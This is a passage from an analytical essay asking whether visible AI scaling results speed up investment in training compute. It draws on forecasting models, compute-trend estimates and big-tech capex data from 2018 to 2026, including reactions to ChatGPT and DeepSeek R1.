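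The date of wake-up is also fragile. Davidson set how much compute AI needs to automate 20% and 100% of tasks, and the model's code fills in the rest with a fixed formula. If someone keeps his 20% figure but assumes that automating the hardest tasks takes 1,000 times as much compute as he thought, the formula lowers the compute needed to automate 5% of tasks about twelvefold. Wake-up then comes around two and a half years earlier, even though the difficulty of the hardest tasks shouldn't make investors wake up sooner.

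The essayist Scott Alexander reports in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* that Davidson guessed wake-up would come around 2034. In 2023, Alexander already thought this was far too late and wondered whether wake-up had happened. He suggested that Davidson used a single date for convenience and that people were waking up gradually. If so, the growth rate may never show a clear break, even if demonstrations have had a large effect.

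Davidson mentioned that Epoch AI was working on a model that would derive investment from future profits. Epoch AI has since released GATE, a model of AI and the economy centered on a feedback loop. Investment pays for more compute, which is used to train and run AI systems that can automate more work. This loop also works through automation rather than publicity.

### A boom that depends on belief

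*Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) gives a reason why investors' beliefs might matter even if investors learn nothing new about AI. It describes an economy that could settle at either a low or a high level of capital (all machines and equipment, including AI chips), depending on what investors expect.

Two features of AI make this possible. First, AI can do workers' tasks. Each additional machine usually earns less than the one before, because there are only so many workers to use it. But adding AI is like adding workers, so for a while the return on capital stops falling. Second, AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. More saving lowers interest rates, which makes future earnings worth more today. Caballero calls this last effect the funding feedback.

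The figures below are invented but follow the pattern in his model. A unit of capital costs $1 to build and loses 20% of its value each year. If conditions never changed, it would be worth its yearly earnings divided by the sum of the interest rate and that 20%.

| Amount of capital | Yearly earnings | Interest rate | Value if conditions never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 cents | 10% | $1.00 |
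| Early in the boom | 27 cents | 9% | $0.93 |
| Halfway | 27 cents | 7% | $1.00 |
| Late in the boom | 27 cents | 5.5% | $1.06 |
| High | 24 cents | 4% | $1.00 |

At the low level, capital is worth what it costs, so firms replace what wears out but have no reason to expand. The same is true at the high level, where each unit of capital earns less but interest rates are lower too. The halfway point also balances, but the economy wouldn't stay there. A little more capital would lower interest rates and make further building profitable, and a little less would do the opposite.

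To get from the low level to the high one, the economy has to pass through the early boom, when current conditions justify a price of only 93 cents. Firms will expand only if investors pay more than $1, and investors will do that only if they expect the boom to continue. If they expect it to, share prices jump, firms build, owners grow richer and interest rates fall, which eventually justifies the high prices. With the same technology and costs, prices stay low and nobody builds if investors don't expect the boom to continue, which also proves them right.

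This is also why the boom can collapse. If investors lose confidence partway through, prices drop, firms stop replacing worn-out capital, and the economy returns to the low level. The pessimism is then self-fulfilling. Caballero gives bad news about AI's capabilities, a financial shock and a change of mood as possible triggers, none of which requires AI itself to get worse.

In the model, the boom also requires expansion to be moderately difficult. If firms could add capital very easily, share prices would stay too close to the cost of building it to drive a boom. If expansion were extremely hard, share prices would have to rise implausibly high. Caballero assumes that AI falls somewhere in between.

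His model contains no demonstrations, and investors' beliefs simply change, but a demonstration could plausibly change them. An investor in this economy needs to know what other investors will do, and a launch that everyone watches helps with that even if it contains no technical surprise. On this reading, a public trend in compute could raise investment just because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. Private sales figures, however impressive, couldn't coordinate investors in the same way.

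A disappointing launch would coordinate people just as well as a successful one. If Caballero is right, publicity makes investment more volatile and could end a boom as easily as start one.

Even a successful boom doesn't produce lasting acceleration. When prices jump, firms immediately invest more, and investment stays high while AI spreads. Investment then declines until firms are only replacing capital that wears out. The boom therefore raises capital over many years to a permanently higher level, where it stops growing.

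Caballero also studies capital in the whole economy, not the largest training runs. He describes his work as "a possibility argument" and doesn't claim that today's valuations fit it. His model would be hard to check at this stage, because interest rates can stay high early in the boom, when building uses so many resources, and they fall sharply only later. High interest rates in the first years therefore don't show whether such a boom is happening.

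### How past spending forecasts fared

If visible scaling speeds up spending, forecasters who ignored this effect should have guessed too low. Two well-known sets of forecasts allow a rough test.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made one set of forecasts in 2020 as part of a model of when AI might transform the economy. The other set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and 31 or 32 of them answered the relevant questions. Hadshar compared their median answers with Cotra's in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

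| Source | Cost of the most expensive run | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion in 2025 | Doubling every 2.5 years after 2025 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million in 2024 | Doubling every 8.4 years until 2050 |
| Epoch AI's estimates of what happened | About $500 million in 2025 | Doubling about every 7 months since 2020 |

Cotra's figure was about twice the cost of the largest known run in 2025. The superforecasters' figure was about a fourteenth of that run's cost, but it was for 2024. If costs grew 3.5x between 2024 and 2025, the largest run in 2024 would have cost around $140 million, four times their forecast.

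The superforecasters did worse on the longer trend. They expected spending to double every 8.4 years from $35 million, which gives only about $300 million in 2050, and developers probably passed that amount in 2025. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The slower spending growth they predicted was the biggest reason.

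The superforecasters' forecast failed too early for ChatGPT to explain the miss, which weakens it as evidence for the feedback view. They submitted their last forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and then spending took off. But Hadshar found that, by Epoch AI's estimates, a training run had already cost more than $35 million by 2023. That run was probably GPT-4's, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, too soon for ChatGPT's success to have paid for it. An earlier demonstration such as GPT-3 might have helped, but the superforecasters had had two years to take GPT-3 into account.

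A simpler explanation is that they expected growth to nearly stop. Many of them estimated the current cost and multiplied it by a modest factor. Costs had been growing much faster than that for years and didn't slow down, so these guesses would have been too low even without an acceleration.

Cotra's method is more informative. She estimated how much companies would be willing to spend on a whole AI project if they had a strong incentive to build transformative AI, and what share of that would go to the final training run. She didn't assume that spending would respond to earlier demonstrations, but her forecast was still too high. In 2022, two years after GPT-3, she lowered her estimate of the probability of a $1 billion run by 2025. Her forecast may have been more accurate than it looks, because she expected the most expensive run to be unreleased. According to Hadshar, she thought such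 runs would cost two to eight times as much as released ones.

A steady trend can account for much of the growth. Davidson put the cost of PaLM, a language model Google announced in 2022, at about $10 million. If the cost of the largest run had grown 3.5x a year from there, it would have reached about $430 million in 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. At the 2.4x a year that Cottier and colleagues found, it would have reached only $140 million. The difference might be due to acceleration, but Cottier and colleagues also measured cost differently. Neither calculation is a true forecast from 2022, because both growth rates come partly from later models.

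Davidson's model also underestimated growth in effective compute. In the original version, effective compute grew about 2.5x a year, but a 2025 update found that Epoch AI's measurements implied about 12x. This correction alone moved the model's predicted date for full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half the gap comes from algorithmic progress rather than investment. Davidson had assumed that algorithms would improve about 1.3x a year, whereas Epoch AI estimated about 3x.

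The update corrected the rest by assuming a higher growth rate for compute, without making investors more responsive to what they see. It then assumed that compute growth would slow from 2025 on. At the old pace, each leading AI company would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers for training by around 2030, and about as much again on serving customers. According to the update, investors are unlikely to fund this spending unless AI systems appear to be very close to human-level general intelligence.

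## Whether growth sped up after scaling became public

If visible growth in frontier training compute makes that growth faster, it should have sped up once people could see it. OpenAI published a chart of the trend in May 2018, presented GPT-3 in May 2020 and launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so we can compare growth before and after each date. The results conflict. Growth in the largest runs had nearly stopped by the time the chart came out, and it picked up again after GPT-3. Estimates since ChatGPT are too uncertain to show another change.

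### OpenAI's chart

In "AI and Compute", Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated the training compute of 15 AI systems, from AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, to DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero from late 2017. They picked well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail to estimate it.

Training compute was estimated by counting operations directly where possible and otherwise from the hardware used, usually assuming 33% utilization. For AlexNet, both methods give about 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

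Along the fitted line, training compute doubles every 3.4 months, or grows 11.5-fold a year. The research group AI Impacts quotes an earlier wording of the post that gives 3.5 months. AlphaGo Zero used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had five years earlier. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

Amodei and Hernandez thought this growth came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. They thought it could continue for several more years, because the chips for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars to buy and companies already owned far more chips for inference, which they could switch to training.

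In 2019, OpenAI extended its analysis of training compute to include systems going back to 1959. Before 2012, compute had doubled about every two years, and AI's booms and busts had barely affected that rate. This is only weak evidence against the feedback view, because the older estimates are accurate to within a factor of ten at best, and much of the money in those booms went to expert systems, which follow hand-written rules and need no training.

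### The dispute over what followed

*“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) reports that the trend in training compute that OpenAI identified ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Lyzhov estimated the compute of several large projects since 2018 and found that compute for the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. GPT-3 used about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Returning to OpenAI's trend line would have required a model trained with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov estimated would cost $200 million to $1.5 billion.

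This finding depended partly on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. An earlier estimate put its training compute at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to keep the trend roughly on track, assuming that DeepMind had trained 600 agents for 14 days each. Lyzhov replied that the 14 days covered the whole group, and that DeepMind's later paper described 12 agents training for 44 days. Those figures gave 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A commenter then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused single chips with boards that hold several, and lowered the estimate to 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest, but the commenter's correction strengthened Lyzhov's case.

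Lohn and Musser seemed to disagree, writing in 2022 that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. But they also put GPT-3 at about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, compared with 20,000 on the trendline. At that growth rate, a fivefold shortfall amounts to a delay of only eight months.

| Analysis | Systems counted | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2018 | 15, from AlexNet to AlphaZero | Compute doubled every 3.4 months |
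| Lyzhov, 2021 | The same, plus GPT-3, AlphaStar, AlphaFold, BigGAN, Meena, Image GPT and two GShard models | The largest run didn't quite double from 2018 to 2021 |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | OpenAI's systems, plus GPT-3 | The old doubling time roughly held until GPT-3 |

Both readings fit the same data because AlphaGo Zero was far above Lohn and Musser's trendline. Extended backward, the trendline passes through about 34 petaFLOPS-days in October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero used about 1,700. GPT-3 was slightly late relative to the trendline and barely exceeded the previous record.

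The comparison with the previous record matters more for the feedback view, because the question is how fast the largest runs grew. Lohn and Musser's own figures agree with Lyzhov on this comparison. By their count, GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. The first 300,000-fold increase took five years, and the next doubling took more than two and a half years.

Lohn and Musser also suspected that a slowdown had begun. Nvidia and Microsoft had announced a larger model, Megatron-Turing NLG, in October 2021. The developers hadn't published its training time, so Lohn and Musser couldn't calculate its compute and instead used the developers' earlier estimate for a model almost twice as large. Even that model would have been a year behind the trend.

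Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) tried to reconcile these results in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, using a dataset of 123 systems. They proposed that OpenAI had combined ordinary models, whose training compute had grown at a steady pace since about 2010, with much larger models that a few companies had started training in late 2015. Their results, converted to yearly growth, are as follows:

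| Group | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 9.5x | 6.3x |
| Ordinary models | 6.3x | 7.2x |
| Very large models | 16x (from September 2015) | 2.6x |

The second period starts five months before OpenAI published its chart. The growth rate of training compute changed by less than the margin of error for ordinary models and fell sharply for very large ones. Sevilla and colleagues weren't confident in the division between the two groups, because they had first picked out the large models by eye. But they found no speedup among the largest models however they separated the groups.

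Suggested causes of the slowdown include the chip shortage of 2020–2022, the difficulty of splitting a model across many chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept secret. The chart could still have sped up growth, with these causes outweighing its effect, but there is no sign of this in the data.

Their explanation for the jump in late 2015 gives more support to a link between publicity and spending. They cite rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3, and suggest that media attention might have justified the cost of the two game-playing programs. If so, DeepMind was partly paying for a demonstration. That would explain a few expensive runs, but spending money to get attention is different from a company spending more because it saw somebody else's model.

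### The shape of the curve up to 2024

Epoch AI tested whether growth was accelerating, using models released up to May 2024. It compared four curves: steady exponential growth, growth that changes pace at some date, growth with a sudden jump, and hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Feedback strong enough to keep accelerating the trend would produce something like the hyperbolic curve.

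For frontier models, the hyperbolic curve fit worst. Epoch AI repeated the test on about a thousand random resamples of the data, and steady growth fit better than the hyperbolic curve in practically all of them. A curve with a change in growth rate fit better than steady growth, but the change was the slowdown around 2018. Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.2x a year since then, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including both lowers the estimate to 3.3x.

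The result for notable models of all sizes is less clear. Steady growth fit the data slightly better overall, but the hyperbolic curve fit better in about a quarter of the resamples, so Epoch AI couldn't rule out an acceleration. Epoch AI estimated that compute grew 4.4x a year from February 2022 to May 2024, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. Annual growth could have halved or doubled after ChatGPT's release without showing up in this test.

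In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) also found that a line with a slowdown fit Epoch AI's data on the largest models far better than a straight one. He noted that the wait for each new GPT model had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and concluded that companies seemed more reluctant to increase their spending. But OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about 700 days after GPT-4, and training costs kept rising. There was strong evidence that growth was slower than in the 2010s, but this didn't mean it would keep slowing.

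### From one record run to the next

Another way to look for acceleration is to calculate the growth in compute between successive record training runs. This method covers models released after Epoch AI's test, but each growth rate depends on only two estimates.

| From | To | Time between them | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 (2 × 10^23 FLOP) | GPT-3, May 2020 (3 × 10^23) | 2.6 years | 1.5x | 1.2x |
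| GPT-3, May 2020 (3 × 10^23) | GPT-4, March 2023 (2 × 10^25) | 2.8 years | 67x | 4.5x |
| GPT-4, March 2023 (2 × 10^25) | Grok 3, February 2025 (4.6 × 10^26) | 1.9 years | 23x | 5.1x |
| GPT-4, March 2023 (2 × 10^25) | Grok 4, July 2025 (5 × 10^26) | 2.3 years | 25x | 4.0x |

The figures for GPT-4 and both Grok models are outsiders' estimates. If we stop at Grok 3, the growth rates are 1.2x, 4.5x and 5.1x, which looks like the acceleration the feedback view predicts. If we stop five months later, at Grok 4, the last rate drops to 4.0x and growth appears to have slowed since GPT-4.

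The rise from 1.2x to 4.5x a year depends on where the series starts. AlphaGo Zero is an odd starting point because it spent most of its compute simulating games. The largest language system in OpenAI's chart was Google's Neural Machine Translation from 2016, at about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. Growth from that system to GPT-3 was about 2.8x a year, rather than 1.2x. This starting point is also uncertain, because OpenAI's estimate of the system's compute includes a guessed factor of about 32 for differences between the research model and the one Google used.

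GPT-4 ends one interval and starts the next, so an error in its compute estimate affects both growth rates. If the estimate is too low, growth looks too slow before GPT-4 and too fast after it. Lohn worked backward from OpenAI's claim to have spent $100 million on GPT-4 and got between 1.4 × 10^25 and 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on the price of chips. A twofold error in Epoch AI's estimate is therefore quite possible and would be enough to reverse the result.

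| GPT-4's training compute | Growth per year, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Growth per year, GPT-4 to Grok 3 | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.5x | 7.3x | Strong acceleration |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.5x | 5.1x | Slight acceleration |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.8x | 3.5x | Slowdown |

The series can't be extended reliably into 2026 because the largest training run is probably undisclosed. Grok 4 was still the largest known run in July 2026. If no developer had trained anything larger by then, growth since GPT-4 would average only 2.6x a year. Steady growth of 4–5x a year from Grok 4 would put the largest run at 3–4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026.

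Developers probably had the hardware to come close, though this doesn't show that any of them used it that way. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. xAI's Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024, so the record should have reached about 800,000 by June 2026. At 30% utilization, a site that size could perform about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, nearly four times the total used to train Grok 4, and developers can combine several sites.

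### The surge in chips after ChatGPT

Chip sales show a clearer change after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew at a rate of about 6x a year in 2023, but has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

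The surge supports the idea that demonstrations can speed up spending for a while, but it counts against a feedback that keeps accelerating growth. In the model described earlier, growth is *a* + *k* times the previous year's growth. On the logarithmic scale, growth fell from 1.79 to 0.92. Even if feedback were the only source of growth (*a* = 0), *k* would be at most about 0.5, well below the 1 that lasting acceleration requires.

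That calculation assumes that buyers respond within a year and can get the chips they want. In 2023, they often couldn't get them, so some of the demand that ChatGPT created may have led to sales only later. Nvidia's H100 was also becoming widely available that year and might have produced part of the surge even without ChatGPT. Some of the chips were used for inference, so customer demand may also explain part of the surge.

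### When developers stopped publishing compute

The decline in disclosure allows another test. If published compute figures drive spending, spending should grow more slowly when developers stop publishing them.

OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute along with its results. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 still showed how performance improved with compute, but according to Lohn, it gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so readers couldn't tell how much OpenAI had used. By the end of that year, Lohn wrote, AI companies treated the size of their largest models as proprietary. Meta was an exception and published details of Llama 3.1 405B.

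As far as the estimates show, training compute grew about as fast in the two years after GPT-4 as in the years before it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still increasing their spending on compute three- to fourfold a year in late 2026.

Spending can therefore grow rapidly without exact, official compute figures. This weakens the version of the feedback view in which a published trend attracts money by itself, but doesn't refute it, because spending might have grown even faster with full disclosure. Epoch AI and others also kept publishing trends based on estimates, and an investor who wants to know roughly how fast the field is scaling may not care about a twofold error.

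The test provides almost no evidence about the effect of a model's results, because developers released their models to hundreds of millions of people even though they hid how much compute they used to train them.

Clusters and budgets became more visible during the same years, as companies announced huge data centers and outsiders could follow their construction. Rivals and suppliers may have begun to watch construction sites instead of reading about training compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. Epoch AI's estimate of the doubling time since August 2024 is shorter, at seven months, but its series starts at about the time xAI opened Colossus 1, and the two datasets may not count sites in the same way.

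Developers' secrecy about compute figures also suggests they think the figures would help competitors decide what to build. If they expected the figures mainly to attract investors, they would want to publish them. The secrecy fits the part of the feedback view in which rivals learn from one another, although developers may also want to hide costs from customers or avoid attention from regulators.

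### Why the timing can't show the cause

Even a clear acceleration after a demonstration wouldn't show that the demonstration caused it. One reason is that the response can take years. A company that saw ChatGPT in late 2022 and decided to build one of the largest data centers might have waited until late 2024 to use it. Training, improving and releasing a model would then have taken until 2025. Epoch AI's test for acceleration ended in May 2024, too early to detect that response. A company that already had the chips could have responded much faster, so the effect wouldn't appear at a single date.

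The demonstrations also came too close together to separate their effects. GPT-4 appeared nearly three years after GPT-3 and nearly five years after OpenAI's chart. GPT-3 better explains the growth that led to GPT-4 if companies take about two years to respond, while the chart better explains it if they take four. With only three or four record runs to compare, the data fit either delay.

Famous runs are also poor starting points, because a run often becomes famous for being unusually large. AlphaGo Zero used about 50 times the trendline amount of compute, so growth measured from it was almost certain to look slow, and growth measured from the lull that followed was likely to look fast. Both would be true even if nobody had reacted to AlphaGo Zero.

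The hardest problem is that demonstrations and later spending can have the same cause. Suppose a developer's private experiments convince it that scaling works. It trains a large model, releases it and orders chips for an even larger one. An outsider sees a demonstration and then faster growth in compute. But the developer had decided to scale up before the public saw anything, and it might have ordered the same chips if it had kept the first model secret.

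While at OpenAI, Dario Amodei co-wrote "AI and Compute" in 2018 and the 2020 papers on scaling laws and GPT-3. He now runs Anthropic, one of the largest buyers of compute. He didn't need the public reaction to GPT-3 to learn that larger models were better, so his decisions to scale up aren't evidence that demonstrations persuade people, although Anthropic's investors may well have needed persuading.

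Field-wide data can't distinguish people like Amodei from those who changed their plans because of what they saw. Individual companies' decisions are more informative, especially when a company had the money and chips to scale up but did so only after a rival succeeded.

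## Whether firms spend more because of what rivals show

### GPT-3 and the models that followed

Gwern thought that Google had everything it needed to build GPT-3 except a belief in scaling. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* reaches a similar conclusion about both Google and DeepMind. The study covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. It ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the biggest factor in speeding up development of the others, ahead of donated computing power and free training software.

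DeepMind moved faster than outsiders could tell. By December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, it had trained a better model, Gopher, but it held back the Gopher paper for about nine months. So Andy Jones couldn't have known about Gopher when he looked back in 2021 on his forecast that projects 100 times larger than GPT-3 would appear within months. The forecast was still wrong, since even GPT-4 didn't reach that size.

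It's less clear that GPT-3 caused Gopher. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, recalled that the lab had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived in October 2019, and that GPT-3 added an organizational push. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers, it would have taken another six months for anyone else to discover either the scaling laws or a model as capable as GPT-3 (90% interval: 1 to 18 months). If publication brought the whole trend forward by six months while compute was growing fourfold a year, compute would be twice as high at every later date as it would otherwise have been. The ends of the interval give 1.1 and 8 times. In each case, compute would rise once and then keep growing fourfold a year.

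Meta copied GPT-3 and published the result, OPT-175B, in May 2022. Rethink Priorities estimates that OPT-175B's final training run cost $1.7 million, compared with $12 million (90% interval: $5 million to $33 million) for GPT-3. The difference is partly due to Meta's newer chips. Among public institutions, French research agencies gave about €3 million toward BLOOM, a model from the international BigScience project, and Tsinghua University developed GLM-130B with the Chinese startup Zhipu. These projects spread the technology to more people, but cheaper copies don't increase the size of the largest training run.

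### ChatGPT

Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT launched, and Google responded with its own chatbot, Bard, two weeks later. Google is the better test of whether firms react to what rivals show, because Microsoft had been OpenAI's partner since 2019 and didn't need a public launch to find out what OpenAI's models could do.

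Google's budget changed much later than its product plans. Wachter and Wachter collected the capital spending of five large technology firms, in billions of dollars:

| Firm | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
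| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |

Alphabet's capital spending barely rose in 2023 and then grew by two-thirds in 2024. The five firms' total fell slightly in the first year after ChatGPT's release, but Microsoft's and Oracle's 2023 figures cover only about half of that period because their fiscal years end mid-year.

Chip sales rose sooner. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $3.6 billion in the three months to January 2023, $10.3 billion in the three months to July and $18.4 billion in the three months to January 2024. Smaller cloud companies and startups bought some of these chips. The large firms could also cut other spending to buy more chips without raising their total capex. Amazon's capex, for example, which also covers warehouses, fell by $11 billion in 2023. A demonstration may therefore lead firms to shift spending toward chips within months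 but to raise total capex only a year or more later. By the time budgets grew, customers were paying for AI products, so revenue could explain the increase equally well.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which looks at capex relative to revenue, dates the start of the infrastructure race to 2023 and names Apple as the exception. Apple could have afforded to join in, and its managers saw the same launches as everyone else, but its spending on AI infrastructure didn't jump. The lack of a cloud computing business doesn't fully explain this, because Meta doesn't sell cloud computing either and its capex more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. Seeing a rival succeed isn't enough to make a rich company spend more, because its managers also have to think their own business needs the compute.

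### The announcements of early 2025

In early 2025, AI companies seem to have responded to each other within days. On January 21, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in US data centers over four years. Three days later, Meta said it would spend $60–65 billion on capital expenditures that year. Alphabet and Amazon presented their own plans in early February, and later that month xAI released Grok 3, trained on its Colossus cluster.

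The earnings calendar explains much of this timing. Large US technology companies report fourth-quarter results in late January and early February, and usually present their spending plans for the year at the same time. Three days is also far too short to plan $60 billion of construction. Stargate might have led Meta to publish its figure five days before its results, but that would mean only that the companies were competing for attention.

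The companies' statements can be compared with what they went on to spend, in billions of dollars:

| Firm | Capex in 2024 | Plan for 2025 | Date of the plan | Capex in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 39 | 60–65 | January 24 | 72 |
| Alphabet | 53 | About 75 | February 4 | 91 |
| Amazon | 83 | About 100 | February 6 | 132 |

All three spent between 15% and 32% more than they had planned. If they imitated one another in 2025, they probably did so through these later increases rather than in January. Reporter.gr's *Κύμα δαπανών χωρίς προηγούμενο*, relaying the US broadcaster CNBC, reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all raised their forecasts with their third-quarter results. It attributes this to a race to meet "almost unlimited" demand for AI, which mixes rivalry and demand as explanations.

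### DeepSeek's display of low compute

On January 20, in the middle of these announcements, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. With R1, DeepSeek demonstrated low compute use, which made the release the clearest test of whether firms respond to what rivals show. If firms spend more when a rival shows that it is scaling up, they should at least hesitate when a rival shows that it can manage with less.

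Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives the compute cost of R1's base model as about $5.6 million, plus $294,000 for the reinforcement learning that turned it into a reasoning model. The comparable estimates are $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek reported its own costs and left out earlier experiments, and later analyses raised doubts about its claims. But its prices were public, at $2.19 per million output tokens compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview.

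Investors took a week to react to the release of DeepSeek's R1. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of public attention to January 27, 2025, when DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US app store and Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value. Fortune (2025) quoted an investment manager who thought R1 could "derail the investment case for the entire AI supply chain".

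According to Taboga, Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% and an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1% between the market's close on January 24 and its close on January 27. Among the companies that buy the chips, Alphabet fell 4.2% and Microsoft 2.1%, while Amazon gained 0.2% and Meta 1.9%. We would expect this pattern if investors thought the buyers would need fewer chips. Taboga doesn't remove the effect of other news, and companies were reporting their results at the time, so the figures don't measure the effect of R1 alone.

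R1 changed what investors believed, at least for a while, but it didn't reduce what the large firms spent. Meta repeated its plan for $60–65 billion two days after the crash. Alphabet and Amazon announced their increases eight and ten days after it, and all three firms ended up spending more than they had said they would.

R1 did not reduce spending in 2025, possibly because the firms had already ordered many of that year's chips and buildings. They may also have doubted DeepSeek's figures, or regarded R1 as ordinary progress, since better algorithms make a given level of performance cheaper every year. If existing orders were the main reason, R1 should have reduced spending in 2026, when the firms had had time to adjust. Instead, they forecast spending about twice as much in 2026 as in 2025.

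A fourth reason is that cheaper AI may increase total demand for compute. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. When a task takes a tenth of the compute it used to, total demand rises only if people run more than ten times as many tasks.

Taboga thinks this is what happened. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew almost 40-fold, even though their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

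These figures show that demand kept growing after R1, but not that R1 made it grow faster. OpenRouter is a single marketplace that may have gained customers from elsewhere, and AI agents, which use far more tokens per task, spread during the same months. Some separate evidence suggests that cheap models attract users. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that when DeepSeek released its model, shares of US firms with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those with low exposure. The effect was stronger for firms that were short of money, which suggests that investors expected cheaper models to help more companies adopt AI. But this demand is mostly for inference, so it doesn't necessarily lead to larger training runs.

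R1 also makes the feedback view harder to test. Defenders of that view could argue that firms kept spending because a strong Chinese rival frightened them, however much compute it used. But if firms spend more whether a rival shows high or low compute use, they would be responding to the rival's capability rather than its compute.

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 also gives little support to the feedback view. Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was priced close to the leading US models. Nvidia's shares fell 4.6% over the two trading days around the release, although a model of that scale might have led investors to expect more spending on chips. Two other Chinese developers fell the most, Zhipu by 35.1% and MiniMax by 17.1%. Investors seem to have regarded Kimi K3 mainly as competition for similar companies, though a wider fall in chip shares and renewed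 fighting between the US and Iran also affected prices that week.

### Raising budgets together in 2026

Outsiders kept underestimating how much the large firms would spend. *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (Axios, February 2026) quoted an economist who said the firms' plans for 2025 had exceeded expectations "by an unusual order of magnitude". The Financial Times counted about $410 billion of capital spending in 2025 at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. That is more than Wachter and Wachter's figures for the same four firms, partly because of Microsoft's fiscal year. After the first-quarter results in April 2026, the four planned to spend up to $725 billion that year.

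Fitzgerald (2026), who regularly tallies these firms' spending in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined guidance at over $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. The firms spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They told investors that spending would rise again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely.

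Between January and July, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each raised the midpoint of their guidance by 10–11%, but such similar increases don't necessarily mean that they were matching one another. Alphabet and Meta each added $10 billion to their budgets on the same day in April. Neither could have been reacting to the other's announcement, because all four firms published their results within two minutes of each other, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*.

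The firms could have been reacting to earlier announcements or to the same conditions. Meta attributed its increase partly to more expensive components, and memory prices were rising for everyone. To that extent, the firms were paying more for the same equipment, so their budgets would have risen together even if they had ignored their rivals.

### The reasons executives give

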